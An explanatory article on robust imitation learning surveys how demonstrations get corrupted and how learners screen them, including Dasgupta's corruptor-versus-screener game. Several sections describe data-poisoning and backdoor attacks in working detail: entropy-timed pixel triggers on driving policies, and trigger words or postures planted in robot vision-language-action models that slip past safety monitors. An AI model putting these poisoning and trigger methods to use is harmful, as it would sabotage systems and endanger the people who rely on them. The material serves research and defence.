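# Robust imitation learning from corrupted demonstrations through adversarial training games

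## Imitation learning, corrupted demonstrations and two-player games

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of someone or something that already has it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called the expert. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a hand-written controller or another trained model. Engineers use imitation learning for self-driving cars and robots because showing a task is often much easier than writing a formula that rewards doing it well. Some theorists now also describe the training of language models on human text as imitation learning.

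In imitation learning, the learner has no independent standard of good behaviour, so it copies whatever the recordings contain, including mistakes and sabotage. Robust imitation learning studies how to recover the expert's behaviour when some of the recordings are wrong. One family of methods treats this problem as a game between two players. The word "adversarial" has several meanings in this work. The adversary is sometimes a saboteur and sometimes a component of the training procedure that doesn't represent anyone.

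### States, policies and returns

A car approaching a traffic light must brake if the light is red. The state is everything the decision depends on: the colour of the light, the distance to the stop line and the car's speed. The actions are to brake, hold speed or accelerate. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, so a careful driver's policy gives braking a probability of 1 when the light is red and the line is near. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one journey, and a demonstration is a trajectory that a demonstrator recorded for the learner.

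Each step also carries a reward, and the return is the total reward in one episode (here, one journey). Suppose the car earns 1 for crossing the junction legally and 0 otherwise. An imitation learner never sees these rewards. Researchers use them afterwards to measure how far the learner's return falls short of the expert's.

The occupancy measure takes more explaining. It records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted by a factor γ per step:

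ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state at time t is s).

Let γ be 0.9 and let the car meet the red light exactly once, at t = 2. A driver who always brakes there has occupancy 0.9² = 0.81 on the pair (red light, brake) and 0 on (red light, accelerate). A driver who runs one red light in ten has occupancies of 0.729 and 0.081 on the same pairs. Dividing each of these by their sum recovers the probabilities of braking and accelerating, 0.9 and 0.1. The same division recovers the policy from any occupancy measure, so each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore matches the expert's policy.

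### Behaviour cloning, DAgger and GAIL

Behaviour cloning is the simplest imitation learning method. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the state as the input and the demonstrated action as the correct output. Training usually minimises the average log loss, −log π(a|s), over the dataset. The loss is large when the policy gives the demonstrated action a low probability.

The classical objection to cloning is that errors compound. Suppose the cloned policy errs with probability p in the states that the expert visits. Its first error can put the car in a state that no demonstration covers, such as ten metres from a red light at full speed. The data don't constrain the policy there, so it may err at every remaining step. Summing over the possible times of the first error gives a bound on total errors that grows with H²p over a journey of H steps, compared with Hp if errors did not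 compound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give this as the guarantee for cloning in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, taking it from earlier work by two of them, and note that some problems do show quadratic growth. With 100 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, the bound allows 10 errors, while Hp is 0.1.

That picture was accepted for over a decade but is now only partly right. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the quadratic growth came from measuring error one step at a time. Summing the log loss over a trajectory gives the negative log-probability of all its actions, so minimising this sum fits the distribution of whole trajectories. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite set Π of candidate policies, and returns lie between 0 and R, the shortfall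 in return after n demonstrations is of order R·log|Π|/n, without the extra factor of H in the older analysis. The improvement requires the policy to use the same parameters at every time step. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow as the task got longer.

For continuous actions, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer execution error exponentially larger in H than its error on the expert's data, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and gives the learner too little data to distinguish them. Each expert's policy stabilises its own system and destabilises the other.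 Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate the expert poorly, and any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well becomes unstable in one of them. This is a worst-case construction, so it does not contradict the walking-robot result. Ways to avoid the failure include policies that commit to several actions at a time and expert data that cover a wide enough range of states.

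None of these results depends on the demonstrator being good, and Foster and colleagues explicitly allow an arbitrary demonstrator. If the recordings come from a mixture of careful and reckless drivers, a better cloning algorithm copies that mixture more faithfully.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, attacks compounding errors by changing where the data come from. Ross and colleagues proposed the following loop:

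1. Collect demonstrations from the expert and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the current policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to the dataset, retrain on everything so far, and return to step 2.

In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. The expert now also labels the situation in which the car has overshot its braking point. If one wrong action reduces later performance by at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss in performance grows with uHp instead of H²p, where p is now the error probability in the states that the learner itself visits. Where recovery is easy, u is a small constant. The proof relies on the no-regret property, which means that over many rounds the average loss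 of the chosen policies approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. DAgger needs an expert who will keep providing labels, and it treats those labels as correct.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains a policy and a discriminator together. The discriminator learns to distinguish state-action pairs in the demonstrations from pairs that the policy produces in the environment, and the policy receives reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as demonstrations. Ideally, training ends with the policy's occupancy measure matching that of the demonstrations, which is the right target only if the demonstrations are clean.

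### How demonstrations go wrong

If 10 of 100 demonstrations show a car accelerating through a red light, a cloned policy that fits these data well accelerates there with probability 0.1. Over a journey with 20 red lights, it runs at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the car always took the most probable action instead, it would brake every time. But this doesn't help in states that only the corrupted demonstrations reach, such as when the car is already inside the junction against a red light, because the policy has no clean data there.

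How much a learner can do about this depends on what produced the bad data. The mildest model is random action noise. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, write the noisy demonstrator's policy as

π_η(a|s) = (1 − η)·π_E(a|s) + η·ν(a|s),

where π_E is the expert policy, ν is some noise distribution and η is the per-step error rate. At each step the demonstrator acts as the expert would with probability 1 − η, and otherwise takes an action from the noise. The demonstrator really executes the noisy action, so it also changes which states come next. No one chooses the errors. Even so, Sriraman and colleagues show that a learner with a fixed dataset can need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon if it is to match the clean expert, whereas one that can keep querying the demonstrator avoids this.

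The per-step error rate η is easy to confuse with the corruption rate ε, the share of the dataset that is corrupted. ε depends on whether corruption is counted by step or by whole demonstration. With η = 0.01 and demonstrations of 100 steps, 1% of the steps are corrupted, but about 63% of the demonstrations contain at least one corrupted step. A method that discards entire trajectories therefore faces a very different problem from one that discards single state-action pairs, even on the same data, and a tolerance of "20% corruption" means little unless the unit is given.

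Incompetent demonstrators are worse than noisy ones because their mistakes are consistent. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists typical human failings: drivers overshoot turns, hesitate, or move jerkily because the controls are coarse. Someone who always brakes too late produces a coherent policy, and more data from that person only makes the wrong policy clearer. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, model the dataset as a mixture of occupancy measures,

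ρ_data = (1 − ε)·ρ_E + ε·ρ_N,

where ρ_N belongs to a non-expert policy with a lower expected reward than the expert's. They assume ε below one half, so that the expert supplies most of the data.

Huber's contamination model, from robust statistics, also treats the data as a mixture but does not restrict its second part. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the true distribution and a share ε from an arbitrary source, which need not be a policy. It could be a broken sensor that shows the car jumping fifty metres between frames, or a log from a different vehicle. However, the source cannot depend on which clean samples were drawn.

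*Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines an adversary who inspects a clean dataset of state-action pairs, then overwrites any fraction ε of them, with ε below one half, with arbitrary values. Which pairs the adversary overwrites matters as much as what it replaces them with. If only 3% of the recordings show braking on a wet road, an adversary who can overwrite 3% of the data can erase every one of them. The remaining data are authentic but no longer a fair sample of the expert's driving, whereas under Huber's model the clean data remain a fair sample.

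One half is a natural upper limit on the corrupted fraction in both this definition and the mixture model. If half the dataset can be corrupted, an adversary can fill that half with demonstrations from a second, perfectly consistent driver, and the recordings alone do not show which driver is the real expert. Outside information can identify the expert, for example a reference set (a small set of demonstrations known to be clean).

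The last type of corruption is the planted trigger, or backdoor, where the adversary alters demonstrations so that the trained policy behaves normally except when a chosen signal appears. For example, a car might brake at every red light unless there is a yellow sticker on the pole, in which case it accelerates. This adversary may have no more control than the previous one, and often has less. It belongs at the severe end because ordinary testing doesn't reveal the damage, since the policy's average return stays high until the trigger appears.

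Strictly, an adversarial demonstration is a corrupted demonstration that someone has deliberately made or altered to harm the learner, with or without a trigger. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) applies it to any demonstration that departs from the optimal policy, which would include a nervous beginner's. Results on such data are evidence of how a method handles incompetence and accident, but little evidence of how it would handle an opponent who has studied the defence.

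All of these models concern the training data. A separate literature studies attacks that alter what a policy sees after it has finished training, for example by shining a lamp at the camera so that red looks green. The two threats call for different defences, since a policy protected against one may still be vulnerable to the other. A trigger attack combines them by planting a response during training and sending the signal that sets it off later.

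### The second player

In a minimax game, one player chooses a strategy x to minimise a quantity L(x, y), and the other chooses a strategy y to maximise it. The game is also called zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses. A best response is a strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone.

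Suppose an attacker can corrupt either the daytime or the night-time recordings, and the engineer has time to inspect only one of the two batches. Inspecting the corrupted batch prevents any harm. A missed corruption causes 4 crashes if it is in the daytime batch, where most of the driving is, and 1 if it is in the night-time batch. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because if the engineer always inspects the daytime batch, the attacker will corrupt the night-time batch, and then the engineer should switch too. In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over choices. The engineer inspects the daytime batch with probability 0.8, which makes the expected number of crashes the same for both attacks (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8), and the attacker corrupts that batch with probability only 0.2. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

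In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment before responding. An engineer who publishes a fixed inspection plan is a leader. The best fixed plan is to inspect the daytime batch every time, which results in 1 crash because the attacker reads the plan and corrupts the nighttime batch. Publishing the 80–20 lottery instead brings the average back to 0.8 crashes, provided the attacker cannot see the result of each draw. In a small zero-sum game like this one, the leader does no worse by announcing the best mixed strategy. The order of play can change the outcome when the players' interests are not exactly opposed, for instance because the attacker is penalized for each alteration. When the players are neural networks, it is doubtful whether they will even reach an equilibrium.

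Nothing in this mathematics requires a villain. AIhub's *A unifying game theoretic framework for imitation learning* (2021) presents learning from a fixed dataset, learning with access to the environment and learning with a queryable expert all as zero-sum games between a learner and a discriminator. With access to the environment, the game is

min over π, max over f, of E_π[f(s, a)] − E_πE[f(s, a)],

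where the first average runs over the learner's behaviour and the second over the expert's. The discriminator f looks for whatever feature best exposes the difference between the two, and the learner removes it. Every demonstration in this game can be clean.

The second player can even help the learner. In the method of Hussein and colleagues, one player picks the policy with the highest entropy, a measure of randomness, among those that match certain average features of the weighted demonstrations. The second player sets the weights to make that entropy as low as possible. The players have opposing goals, but Hussein and colleagues expect bad demonstrations to add randomness, so the second player lowers the entropy by discarding them.

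The table sets out the four games on these terms.

| Game | Second player | What it controls | Does it represent an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption against screening | A demonstrator who alters trajectories | The content of some demonstrations, before the learner decides which to accept | Yes |
| Weighting | A player who sets weights | How much each demonstration counts in training | No in the method of Hussein and colleagues, where it helps the learner |
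| Discrimination | A discriminator | The score of each state-action pair, from which the policy's reward comes | No in GAIL; it is part of the training procedure |
| Training on generated corruption | An adversary who produces corrupted examples | The alterations to the examples that the learner trains on | Yes, but a simulated one that the learner's own designers run |

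## How an adversary corrupts demonstrations and what damage follows

The adversary in this section is a person who edits recorded demonstrations before training begins, choosing which ones to alter, which steps to change within them, and what to replace those steps with. These choices determine how badly the trained policy behaves and how easily the learner can find the tampering. In the trigger attacks, the same person also arranges a signal after the policy is deployed.

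### Rewriting the demonstrator's actions

In *Divide and Repair*, Dasgupta (2023) tested two ways of rewriting actions in LunarLander, a simple computer game in which the player lands a two-legged spacecraft on a pad. At each step the player fires the main, left or right engine, or does nothing. Landing on the pad on both legs earns 320 points, crashing loses 100, and using the engines deducts a small amount.

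In the directed attack, the adversary picks a starting point in a trajectory and rewrites the action at every step from there on, until a chosen share of the steps is wrong. Each recorded action gives way to the one that would take the craft farthest from where it really went next:

a′ₖ = argmaxₐ Δ(T(sₖ, a), sₖ₊₁).

Here T(sₖ, a) is the state that action a leads to from state sₖ, sₖ₊₁ is the recorded next state, and Δ is a distance between states. If the pilot fired the left engine to straighten up, the altered recording might show the right engine firing instead. The adversary needs some clean trajectories and, as the formula implies, a way to predict where each action leads. It does not need to know the learner's policy or reward.

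In the gradient-based attack, the adversary calculates how sharply the reward at each step changes with the observation, then swaps the action at the most sensitive step with the action at the least sensitive one, and repeats this until it reaches the limit on changes. The adversary needs access to the learner's policy network and reward function, which is a strong assumption because many imitation learners have no reward function. This access lets the adversary scatter its changes instead of making them in one block. Swapping also leaves the number of times each action occurs unchanged, so counting actions won't reveal the attack.

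Dasgupta recorded 1,000 clean trajectories from an agent that had mastered the game, then corrupted them with four attacks: the gradient-based attack and the directed attack started at the beginning, middle or end. The corruption rate ε, here the share of trajectories corrupted, was 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, and the share of steps altered within each corrupted trajectory took the same three values. Combining these settings gave 36 corrupted datasets, and Dasgupta trained a policy on each by behaviour cloning. The table gives the median returns for three of the four attacks. A policy trained only on clean trajectories scored about 269.

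| Trajectories altered (ε) | Steps altered in each | Directed, from the beginning | Directed, at the end | Gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 272 | 269 | 274 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 272 | 273 | 266 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 275 | 269 | 267 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −228 | 144 | 218 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −540 | −17 | −49 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −382 | −100 | −96 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −478 | 128 | 131 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | −364 | −49 | −185 |
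| 0.9 | 0.9 | −549 | −528 | −338 |

Altering 30% of the trajectories causes no visible damage, even when 90% of the steps in them are wrong, but altering 60% lowers the return in every case. The total number of wrong steps does not explain this difference. Altering 90% of the steps in 30% of the trajectories corrupts 27% of all steps without visible damage, while altering 30% of the steps in 60% of the trajectories corrupts only 18% but lowers the return to −228 if the changes come at the beginning.

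A likely explanation is majority voting: Dasgupta's policies take the most probable action, so a wrong action changes what the policy does only if it outnumbers the right one at some point in the task. The experiment includes no corruption rates between 0.3 and 0.6, so it does not show where the damage begins. The two harmful rates are also above one half, the natural limit for a learner that has only the recordings. A policy that samples its actions would be less protected at 0.3.

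Early changes usually do more harm than late ones. A wrong engine burn at the start sends the craft off course and leaves more time for errors to compound. The difference nearly disappears when the adversary alters 90% of the steps in 90% of the trajectories, because both attacks then cover most of the data. Individual cells in the table call for some caution, since the return does not fall steadily as the number of altered steps rises.

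### Damage against detection

The adversary gains nothing from a demonstration that the learner throws away. Suppose one alteration would lower the learner's return by 400 points but a screen rejects it 95% of the time, while a milder one would lower it by 50 points and the screen rejects it 10% of the time. If rejected demonstrations do no harm, the expected damage is 20 points from the first and 45 from the second, so the adversary should choose the milder one.

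Dasgupta's results follow this pattern. The screen was a classifier that compares demonstrations with a reference set (described in the next section). When it judged whole trajectories, it accepted all the datasets with ε = 0.3, which were harmless, and rejected every directed attack at the higher rates. The gradient-based attack got through when it altered only 30% of the steps in each trajectory, and it lowered the learner's return by about 50 points at ε = 0.6 and about 140 at ε = 0.9. In another set of runs, the same attack at ε = 0.6 also got through, and the return fell to −45. This attack was the most effective of those that escaped detection, and it required the most knowledge of the learner.

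How unusual a demonstration looks does not reliably show how much harm it does. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, planted defects in 40% of the demonstrations for a simulated robot arm that carries an object to a goal, then tested seven metrics for scoring demonstration quality. The experiment had no adversary, but an adversary might choose one of the defects it used, in which the gripper opens while the arm is carrying the object. The best metric that used only the actions ranked a clean demonstration above a defective one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score for smooth movement ranked the defective demonstration higher about three times in four.

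A metric that also used the states, by comparing each demonstration with its nearest neighbours, got the order right 86% of the time, but filtering with it raised the cloned policy's success rate only from 36% to 48%, compared with 63% with perfect filtering. For shaky or truncated demonstrations, an outlier detector got the order right 97% of the time, and filtering restored nearly all the lost success, although those success rates varied widely between runs. According to Bedi, wobbles average out over many demonstrations, but a specific wrong action at the same stage of the task does not. Bedi chose the dropped object partly because action statistics would not show it, so the failure of the action-only metrics is less surprising than the small gain from filtering with the better metric.

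### Planted triggers

A planted trigger largely escapes this trade-off, because it does no damage until after the learner has finished testing. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) studies a discreet version called a clean-label attack. The adversary never changes the labels, which are the actions that behaviour cloning learns to predict. It can edit the dataset but cannot control training or look inside the finished network. Once the policy is running, the adversary can read the policy's action probabilities and insert the trigger into a limited number of camera frames.

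The test used Car Racing, a driving game with images of 96 by 96 pixels and five actions: accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right and do nothing. The adversary paints a red square of 3 by 3 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, in the corner of some frames in which the demonstrator accelerated. It leaves the recorded actions unchanged. Because the square always coincides with acceleration in the training data, the network learns to use the square as a cue to accelerate.

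Kalra and colleagues put a red square in 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset. The trained policy then accelerated in about 96% of the frames that contained the square, compared with 31% without the attack. In ordinary driving, its average return was 839, against 841 for a policy trained on clean data. The returns were similar because ordinary driving contains no red squares to trigger the shortcut, and the policy still learned to drive from the unmodified frames, which made up most of the data.

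The return began to fall only when the adversary marked more than 70–80% of the acceleration frames, and it collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that extreme poisoning makes training unstable. A simpler explanation may be that at 100%, the demonstrations contain no examples of accelerating without the square, so the policy doesn't learn to accelerate on an ordinary road.

Much depends on when the adversary shows the trigger. With a budget of 100 frames chosen at random, the average return fell only from 833 to 795, since accelerating on a straight road does little harm. Kalra and colleagues then chose frames using the entropy of the policy's action probabilities,

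H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

Low entropy means the policy is nearly certain what to do. They inserted the square in frames where entropy was below 0.005, meaning one action had a probability above 99.9%, and that action was not acceleration. In such a frame the car may be in a sharp bend where only steering will keep it on the road. The average return fell to about −4,700, with a standard error of nearly 1,200.

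A human reviewer can easily spot a red square. A patch of fixed random noise is less conspicuous, but at the same poisoning rate it controlled the policy in only 80% of frames, and the carefully timed attack reduced the return from 858 to 577. The adversary had to mark 20–25% of the acceleration frames to get nearly perfect control with the noise patch. Hiding the trigger therefore makes the attack harder, though far less so than hiding a block of wrong actions.

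### Poisoned robots in 2026

Several groups have since poisoned policies for robot arms, mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers often adapt a general model of this kind with a small set of local demonstrations, so a few poisoned ones can make up a meaningful share of the data.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, added three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones and trained a real robot arm to move a toy brick. The arm never succeeded when the instruction contained a trigger word. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as with an unpoisoned model. However, the trigger word also cut the unpoisoned model's success rate to about 28%, so the poison accounts only for the drop from about 28% to zero. Bühler and Schutera are mainly concerned about open datasets to which anyone can contribute,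 but they do not settle whether so few poisoned episodes would be enough in a much larger dataset.

*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a small change in the arm's starting posture as the trigger, so the trigger did not have to be visible to a camera or appear in the instruction. The adversary controlled only the data, poisoned 10% of it, and later needed physical access to set the posture, as a maintenance technician would have. Across five models and five real tasks, about 90% or more of the triggered runs failed, while success in ordinary runs fell by less than four percentage points. Random movements worked less well as poison than a consistent wrong movement, for the same reason that a noisy demonstrator does less harm than a consistently incompetent one. With random movements, fewer triggered runs failed and ordinary performance got noticeably worse.

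Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, poisoned five episodes for two commercial industrial arms. For each combination of arm and task, at least eight of ten triggered runs failed as planned, for example by dropping a screw during lifting, and at least eight of ten untriggered runs succeeded. Safety monitors on such arms typically enforce limits on position, speed and force, and Zhang and colleagues point out that dropping a screw violates none of these limits.

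Making a robot carry out a different task is harder than making it fail. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned about 1% of the demonstrations and got the robot to complete the attacker's task in 78% of triggered runs in simulation and 46 of 80 on a real arm. But their adversary also controlled how the model was fine-tuned. When they adapted two earlier attacks to the same 1% poisoning rate, the robot usually failed at its proper task in simulation, but completed the attacker's task in only about 13% and 15% of runs.

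The operator can also look for the trigger while the robot is working. The detector in *TMT* (2026) learns a model's normal internal activity and raises an alarm when the activity deviates from it. It flagged between 74% and 100% of triggered runs, depending on the attack, with false alarms in at most 9% of normal ones. Zhang and colleagues blanked out suspicious parts of the background before the image reached the policy. This restored all five triggered runs in a sorting task, while retraining on clean demonstrations restored none. Their method would miss a trigger on the workpiece itself.

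### Which attacks a screen can catch

A screen based on return accepts a demonstration only if it earns about as much reward as a clean one. It should catch long directed attacks and most of the poisoned robot demonstrations above, since those fail the task they are meant to show. An adversary who edits only the actions may leave the recorded rewards unchanged, so someone has to replay the actions or watch the result. The learner also needs a reward function or a person who can recognise success.

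Screening demonstrations by their similarity to a reference set requires no reward signal. It can catch long blocks of wrong actions, or an arm that stands still throughout an episode. It is much weaker against one wrong action at a decisive moment, such as the dropped object in Bedi's audit, and against the scattered changes of a mild gradient-based attack. It may also reject honest demonstrations that do the task in a new way.

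Neither screen is likely to catch Kalra and colleagues' clean-label trigger. The poisoned recordings are real expert demonstrations with the original actions, so they earn the expert's return and follow the expert's path. Only a check of the images could find the nine altered pixels. Both screens would also miss the removal of every wet-road recording if the adversary replaced them with copies of good dry-road driving.

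## The game between a corrupting demonstrator and a screening learner

A demonstrator can probe a fixed screen by trying alterations of different strengths until one gets past it and does harm. If the learner tightens the screen, the demonstrator can go back to milder alterations that still pass. A NATO conference paper by Prithviraj Dasgupta of the US Naval Research Laboratory, whose *Divide and Repair* supplied the attacks in the previous section, models this contest as a game played in rounds. The demonstrator is the adversary and controls how heavily to alter the recordings, but not how the learner screens them or trains on them.

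### One round of the game

A round goes as follows:

1. The demonstrator picks a strength σ, alters the trajectories to that degree and hands them over. The learner does not see σ.
2. The learner sets two thresholds, one for each of two measures of how closely a demonstration resembles clean ones.
3. The learner splits each trajectory into parts and measures every part separately.
4. Depending on the measurements, the learner accepts the part, half-trusts it or discards it.
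5. The learner trains a policy on what is left, using DAgger.

The learner succeeds in a round if the trained policy's return is near the clean level, and the demonstrator succeeds if the return is far below it. Before the next round, the demonstrator can change σ and the learner can move its thresholds.

The game would be easy for the learner if it knew σ. It could accept everything from this demonstrator when σ was close to zero and discard everything when σ was high. It gets some evidence about σ, because heavily altered recordings tend to look strange, but a mildly altered recording can look much like one from an honest pilot on a bad day.

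Splitting the trajectories saves data. Suppose a landing takes 400 steps and the demonstrator has rewritten the last 100. A learner that screens the whole landing at once must either throw away 300 good steps or let in 100 bad ones. Splitting the landing into four equal parts gives three clean parts and one bad part, which is also easier to recognise because it contains no good steps.

DAgger is a less obvious choice here because, if the corrupting demonstrator also answers its requests for labels, corruption can enter again after the screening. The learner would have to screen those labels too, or get them from someone it trusts.

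### Occupancy overlap and Fréchet distance

The first measure compares the state-action pairs in a demonstration with those in clean ones. In its simplest form, the overlap is the share of the demonstration's pairs that also occur in the clean demonstrations. The second measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the shapes of two paths. The usual picture is a person walking along one path and a dog along the other. Either can stop and wait, but neither can turn back, and the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. For two recorded sequences of positions P and Q,

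F(P, Q) = min over pairings, max over pairs (p, q) in the pairing, of the distance between p and q,

where a pairing must keep both sequences in order, match first with first and last with last, and leave no position out.

Suppose a clean landing passes through the positions (0, 3), (0, 2), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where the first number is the distance to the right of the pad and the second is the height. The pilot coasts for two steps, then fires the main engine to soften the touchdown. The table compares four invented demonstrations with this landing.

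| Demonstration | Positions | Actions | Overlap | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (0,3), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) | coast, coast, main engine | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Same path, last action rewritten | (0,3), (0,2), (0,1), (0,0) | coast, coast, coast | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Honest landing one unit to the right | (1,3), (1,2), (1,1), (1,0) | coast, coast, main engine | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| Wrong actions actually flown | (0,3), (0,2), (1,1), (2,0) | coast, push right, push right | 1 of 3 | 2 |

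Suppose a part passes if its overlap is at least 0.8 and its Fréchet distance is at most 1. The exact copy passes both tests and the last demonstration fails both. The other two pass on distance but fail on overlap, even though one teaches the craft to hit the ground without braking and the other is a good landing. A half-trusted category for mixed results would put the sabotaged demonstration and the honest landing together.

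Fréchet distance doesn't depend on the actions, so it stays the same when an adversary rewrites them and leaves the recorded positions alone. Overlap doesn't measure how far apart positions are, so a landing one unit to the right scores as badly as one much farther away. Grouping nearby positions into larger cells would help the honest pilot, but it would also make small alterations harder to detect.

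Dasgupta's papers apply the overlap test in opposite directions. In *Divide and Repair*, a higher occupancy value means that a demonstration is closer to clean. The NATO paper reverses the threshold. That would be right for a measure of difference, but with an overlap measure it would reject the exact copy and accept the landing that drifted off to the right. The *Divide and Repair* convention is the sensible one for an overlap measure.

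### How much the demonstrator gains from a stronger attack

Dasgupta's NATO paper gives the learner's average return at several strengths.

| Strength σ | Average return | Loss compared with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 255 | – |
| 0.27 | 223 | 32 |
| 0.36 | 13 | 242 |
| 0.54 | −223 | 478 |
| 0.81 | −493 | 748 |

The first 0.27 of strength lowers the learner's return by 32 points, and the next 0.09 lowers it by another 210. After that the return keeps falling, but more slowly per unit of strength. A demonstrator who can ignore detection should choose the highest σ available.

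With a screen in place, the demonstrator's best choice of σ depends on how steeply the detection rate rises with σ. Suppose the learner accepts or rejects the whole batch of recordings, and a rejected batch does no harm. If the batch with σ = 0.27 is always accepted, the demonstrator can count on 32 points of damage. This is its best option only if the screen rejects the batch more than 87% of the time at σ = 0.36, more than 93% at σ = 0.54 and more than 95.7% at σ = 0.81. A screen that rejected the σ = 0.81 batch 90% of the time would still leave the demonstrator an expected gain of about 75 points, more than twice the damage at σ = 0.27.

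A single number for strength probably also leaves out some of what determines harm. The four values of σ are all products of the rates 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which Dasgupta used in *Divide and Repair* for the share of trajectories altered and the share of steps altered within each (for instance, 0.27 is 0.3 × 0.9 and 0.36 is 0.6 × 0.6). This suggests that σ is the share of all steps that the demonstrator altered. If so, it is an imperfect guide to harm, because the damage in *Divide and Repair* also depended on how many trajectories contained the changes and how early the changes came. A demonstrator who could alter only a limited number of steps would then want to choose how to spread the changes as well as how many to make.

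Dasgupta ran only preliminary tests of the game and computed no equilibrium. The figures show how much harm a given σ can do, but not where σ and the thresholds would end up if both sides kept adjusting them.

### *Divide and Repair*

*Using options to improve robustness of imitation learning against adversarial attacks* (Dasgupta, 2021) works out the learner's side of the contest in more detail. The paper, where the idea first appeared, considers an expert who is sometimes malicious and gives incorrect demonstrations. An option is a policy for one stretch of a task, with rules for where it can start and when it stops. In tests on a game-playing program, the learner with options resisted both random and strategic changes to the demonstrations better than conventional reinforcement learning did.

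*Divide and Repair* (2023) turns this into a four-stage procedure. The learner first cuts each trajectory into two or three parts. A trained classifier, which replaces the hand-set thresholds of the round-based game, then accepts or rejects each part using occupancy and Fréchet distance. Next, the learner compares the return with that of clean demonstrations, and the ratio between them can override the classifier. Finally, the learner trains a sub-policy for each stretch of the task from the accepted parts and runs the sub-policies in sequence. It uses behaviour cloning instead of DAgger, so no one has to label new states.

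The return check makes up for a weakness of similarity measures. The honest landing one unit to the right looks unfamiliar, but it earns as much as any other landing, so its return is evidence that the pilot knew what to do. A trajectory that follows a familiar path and then crashes earns far less.

The classifier's inputs depend on how many parts each trajectory is cut into. Suppose the adversary rewrites a block covering 30% of a trajectory, and the parts are equal in length. If the block comes at the end, cutting the trajectory in two leaves a clean first half and a second half in which 60% of the steps are wrong. Cutting it in three leaves two clean parts and one that is 90% wrong. If the block is in the middle, cutting in two doesn't help, because each half is 30% wrong, but cutting in three isolates the block in the middle third. If the wrong steps are instead spread evenly, every part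 is about 30% wrong however many parts there are. This is another advantage of the gradient-based attack for an adversary who can carry it out.

The classifier was right 69% to 75% of the time, and false acceptances stayed below 10%, so most of its errors must have been rejections of good parts. These errors are safer than false acceptances, which put wrong actions into the training data. A false rejection only wastes a good recording, as long as the learner has enough other material for that stretch.

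The reference set accounts for much of the reported success. Without a screen, the heavily altered datasets produced returns as low as −549. Dasgupta reports that when the classifier rejected every part, the return after repair was always 268.76 with two parts, the same as the clean baseline, and always 255.52 with three, whichever attack had produced the data. The figures are identical across attacks because, with every altered part gone, the learner trains only on the reference set, which is the same in every run.

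These runs therefore show that the screen can keep bad data out, but not that repairing trajectories helps, because a learner that ignored the suspect demonstrator from the start would have scored the same. Repair could help when the screen accepts only part of a trajectory. The best test would use a reference set too small to teach the task by itself and check whether adding the salvaged parts raises the return above what the reference set achieves alone. The LunarLander reference set was already good enough for a successful landing, which left little room for improvement.

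#### The theorems and what they assume

Dasgupta also argues through theorems that repairing partial trajectories makes better use of the demonstrations without making the learner perform worse. The first claim is plausible because a learner that needs a certain number of examples of each stretch of the task will need fewer trajectories in total if it can keep the clean part of a damaged one.

The second half depends on the accepted parts being as good as clean ones. The proof of the first theorem sets its error term δ to zero, so it covers an ideal case. The measured classifier accepts some altered parts, and one false acceptance at a critical point can matter more than many harmless ones. The theorems give a reason to expect repair to work when screening works, but they don't bound the damage when screening fails.

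The method also needs three things that a learner may not have. One is a clean reference set that covers the whole task. If an adversary can get even a few recordings into this set, the classifier learns an incorrect standard for clean data.

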